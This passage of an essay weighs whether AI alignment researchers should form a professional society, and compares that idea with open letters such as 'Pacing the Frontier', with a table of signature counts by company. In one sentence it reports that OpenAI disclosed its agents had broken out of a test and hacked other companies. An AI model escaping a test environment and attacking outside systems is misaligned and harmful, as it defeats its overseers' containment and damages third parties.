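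Nineteen past, sitting and incoming presidents of AAAI wrote a joint letter about the benefits and risks of AI, which AAAI posted on its website. They encouraged the society and its members to do more on AI safety. However, they signed as individuals and added that their views did not necessarily reflect those of their institutions, so the letter did not establish an AAAI position.

### Open letters as a substitute

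Without a society, alignment researchers have mostly expressed collective views through open letters. Someone drafts a text, others choose whether to sign it, and the organisers decide how to present the signatures. When the Center for AI Safety published its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, it sorted signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and put Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, in the second group. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* identified the computer scientist Bart Selman as a past president of AAAI. Selman also signed the presidents' letter, which did not ask for a pause. Readers could easily have thought that his former office gave the pause letter some backing from AAAI.

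Who signs an open letter about AI depends on what it asks for. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the pause letter, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did. More of those leaders signed the statement on extinction, which asked for no restrictions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and strong public support. Alignment researchers would be among the obvious people to consult about such a consensus, but they have no professional body that could declare one.

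"Pacing the Frontier", a statement for employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, when it had 1,134 signatures. The signatories included Rohin Shah, Tom Everitt, Chris Olah and other well-known alignment researchers, but also a recruiter and a public-sector salesperson. Only employees of these companies could sign, which excluded alignment researchers at universities and non-profits.

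In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a rough comparison of the number of signatures with the number of staff listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

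The companies' alignment researchers are a small fraction of the 26,000 people, so the total would have looked much the same whether all of them had signed or only half. The table also does not show how many people disagreed, because the other 96 per cent include opponents of the letter, people who thought it was too weak and people who never saw it. A ballot of alignment researchers would at least count votes against.

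A society's members can also try to change the wording before it becomes final, whereas most people can only accept or reject a letter. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised "Pacing the Frontier" almost clause by clause. He thought a phrase about realising AI's potential presented a dangerous technology as a good thing that merely needed some care. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of human control. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and right, because people with different views of the danger could then sign it. Under the APS process, a member with Soares's objections could have sent them to the subcommittee during the 30 days, though it might have ignored them.

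Employers had more influence over the text. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters his company had helped shape the letter's language. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. This made it more useful politically, since a company can hardly dismiss a request it has endorsed, but less useful as independent evidence of what researchers think.

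The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects objections to the letter, including that China would not wait for American companies, that the companies could simply stop, and that established companies want rules that keep rivals out. A society would face the same objections. It would have no better answer about China, but an independent society could answer the other two more convincingly, unless most of its members worked for the same companies.

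Letters also have advantages over a society's vote. A signature can show that someone disagrees with their employer, as when Meta's chief scientist signed a letter on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival companies for their talk of doom. People with opposing views can organise their own letter. The programmer Simon Willison describes "Pacing the Frontier" alongside a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two appeared within days of each other. A society would have had to take a position on each subject or say nothing.

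### Why nobody has founded one

Nobody seems to have asked a large number of alignment researchers why they have no society, so the likely reasons have to be inferred from how the field works.

One is money. Unlike the founders of ISCB, alignment researchers have no conference surplus to look after, and the non-profits that receive grants already have bank accounts and staff. Dues could not easily replace the donors' money. If all of the roughly 600 people who worked on technical AI safety in 2025 paid $100 a year, a society would raise

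600 × $100 = $60,000

which would pay the reviewers of about 20 papers at the rate the journal's founders proposed in April 2026. But grants do not prevent researchers from forming a society. The Sloan Foundation's money helped to start the Cognitive Science Society, so alignment's donors could fund one if somebody asked and they liked the idea.

Many alignment researchers work for companies, which may not want them to take public positions. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns except to the companies themselves. According to The Hill, six of the 13 stayed anonymous. Of the first 1,134 people to sign "Pacing the Frontier", 267 (about 24 per cent) also stayed anonymous, even though two of their employers endorsed it.

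Company employees can belong to learned societies. Francesca Rossi of IBM was AAAI's president from 2022 to 2024, and two of the society's current councillors also work at IBM, according to AAAI's list of officers. But AAAI rarely has to decide whether its members' employers should stop their main projects. An alignment society would regularly face such questions, and its officers might have to criticise the companies that pay them.

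Existing societies already meet some of the demand. AAAI publishes alignment papers, and its council includes Zico Kolter, who has worked on attacks on language models and joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Alignment researchers who wanted more influence there could use the petition rule to put a candidate on the ballot. They would need signatures from 500 paid-up members, which would require most of the people who work on technical AI safety, or from 5 per cent of the voters, which might be fewer. Nobody appears to have tried this, so the work of founding a new society is hard to justify.

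The last reason is that researchers disagree about what alignment includes. Riedel and colleagues left this to the Alignment Journal's editorial board, which can decide one paper at a time. A society would have to decide who may vote. It could avoid a definition by admitting anyone who paid, as the American Historical Association does, but a small society would then be easy to take over. If 600 alignment researchers founded one and the first 1,134 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" joined, the signatories would have at least

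1,134 / (1,134 + 600) ≈ 65 per cent

of the votes. The founders could require published work on alignment instead. Somebody would then have to judge whether a paper on melanoma in AAAI's alignment track counted.

The field's founders had little practical need for a society, which probably explains its absence better than employment or disputed boundaries do. Those two factors would make a society difficult to run, but they would not have stopped a determined group from starting one.

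### The case for a society

The best argument for a society is that a few unelected people now have a lot of power over the Alignment Journal, the Alignment Forum and FAR.AI's workshops. They may all be doing a good job, but researchers who disagree cannot vote to replace them. A society that elected the journal's editors would give researchers a vote on who runs the journal, provided more than one candidate stood.

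A society could also hold secret ballots. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that hundreds of employees from rival companies signed a letter on military uses of AI partly to learn where the others stood. They could learn this from a ballot without their employers finding out how anyone voted. A ballot would also be more useful to governments than a letter, because it would show how many alignment researchers opposed a proposal as well as how many supported it.

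A code of conduct might help with problems particular to the field. It could require researchers to disclose shares in AI companies when they publish safety claims, or set rules for describing a dangerous AI capability without teaching readers to use it. Journals and conferences can make such rules, but only for their own authors.

### The case against

A society might give one faction permanent control. Its founders would write the first definition of alignment and know most of the first voters, so they could easily win the first elections. If they adopted a position on how dangerous AI is, everyone who disagreed would be arguing against the official view. Soares and the company researchers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" all worry about AI, but they disagree greatly about what to do. A vote would not settle which of them is right, though outsiders might think it did.

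Good rules could reduce this risk. According to APS's *Policy Statements*, the physicists' Board limits its statements to issues that affect members professionally or academically, or on which scientific evidence can help the public. An alignment society could begin with subjects on which people might agree even if they estimate the danger differently, such as academic access to unreleased models. Elections are a weaker safeguard, because members may re-elect the same people, as they did the chair of ACM's AI group in 2025.

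Speed is a more serious problem. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit long-hidden security flaws, according to Axios. On 4 June Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause AI development, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. If an alignment society had started work on a statement in April and taken as long as APS can, it might not have finished until April 2027. APS lets its Board issue faster statements that last for one year. An alignment society would probably need to rely on statements like these, which would shift power from its members to its officers.

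An alignment society would also take up researchers' time. Somebody would have to organise elections, answer complaints and debate the wording of statements, and in a field of several hundred people this work would often fall to the researchers who already review papers and run workshops. American tax law also requires charities such as AAAI to keep lobbying a minor part of their work, so people who mainly want new laws might be better off with a campaign group.

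A special interest group inside ACM would be easier to try than a new society. ACM already took on the fairness researchers' conference, and its existing AI group elects officers and gives prizes. Alignment researchers would not need to set up a company, write a code of ethics or find a founding donor, but they would need approval from ACM's Council or Executive Committee to issue a statement in ACM's name.
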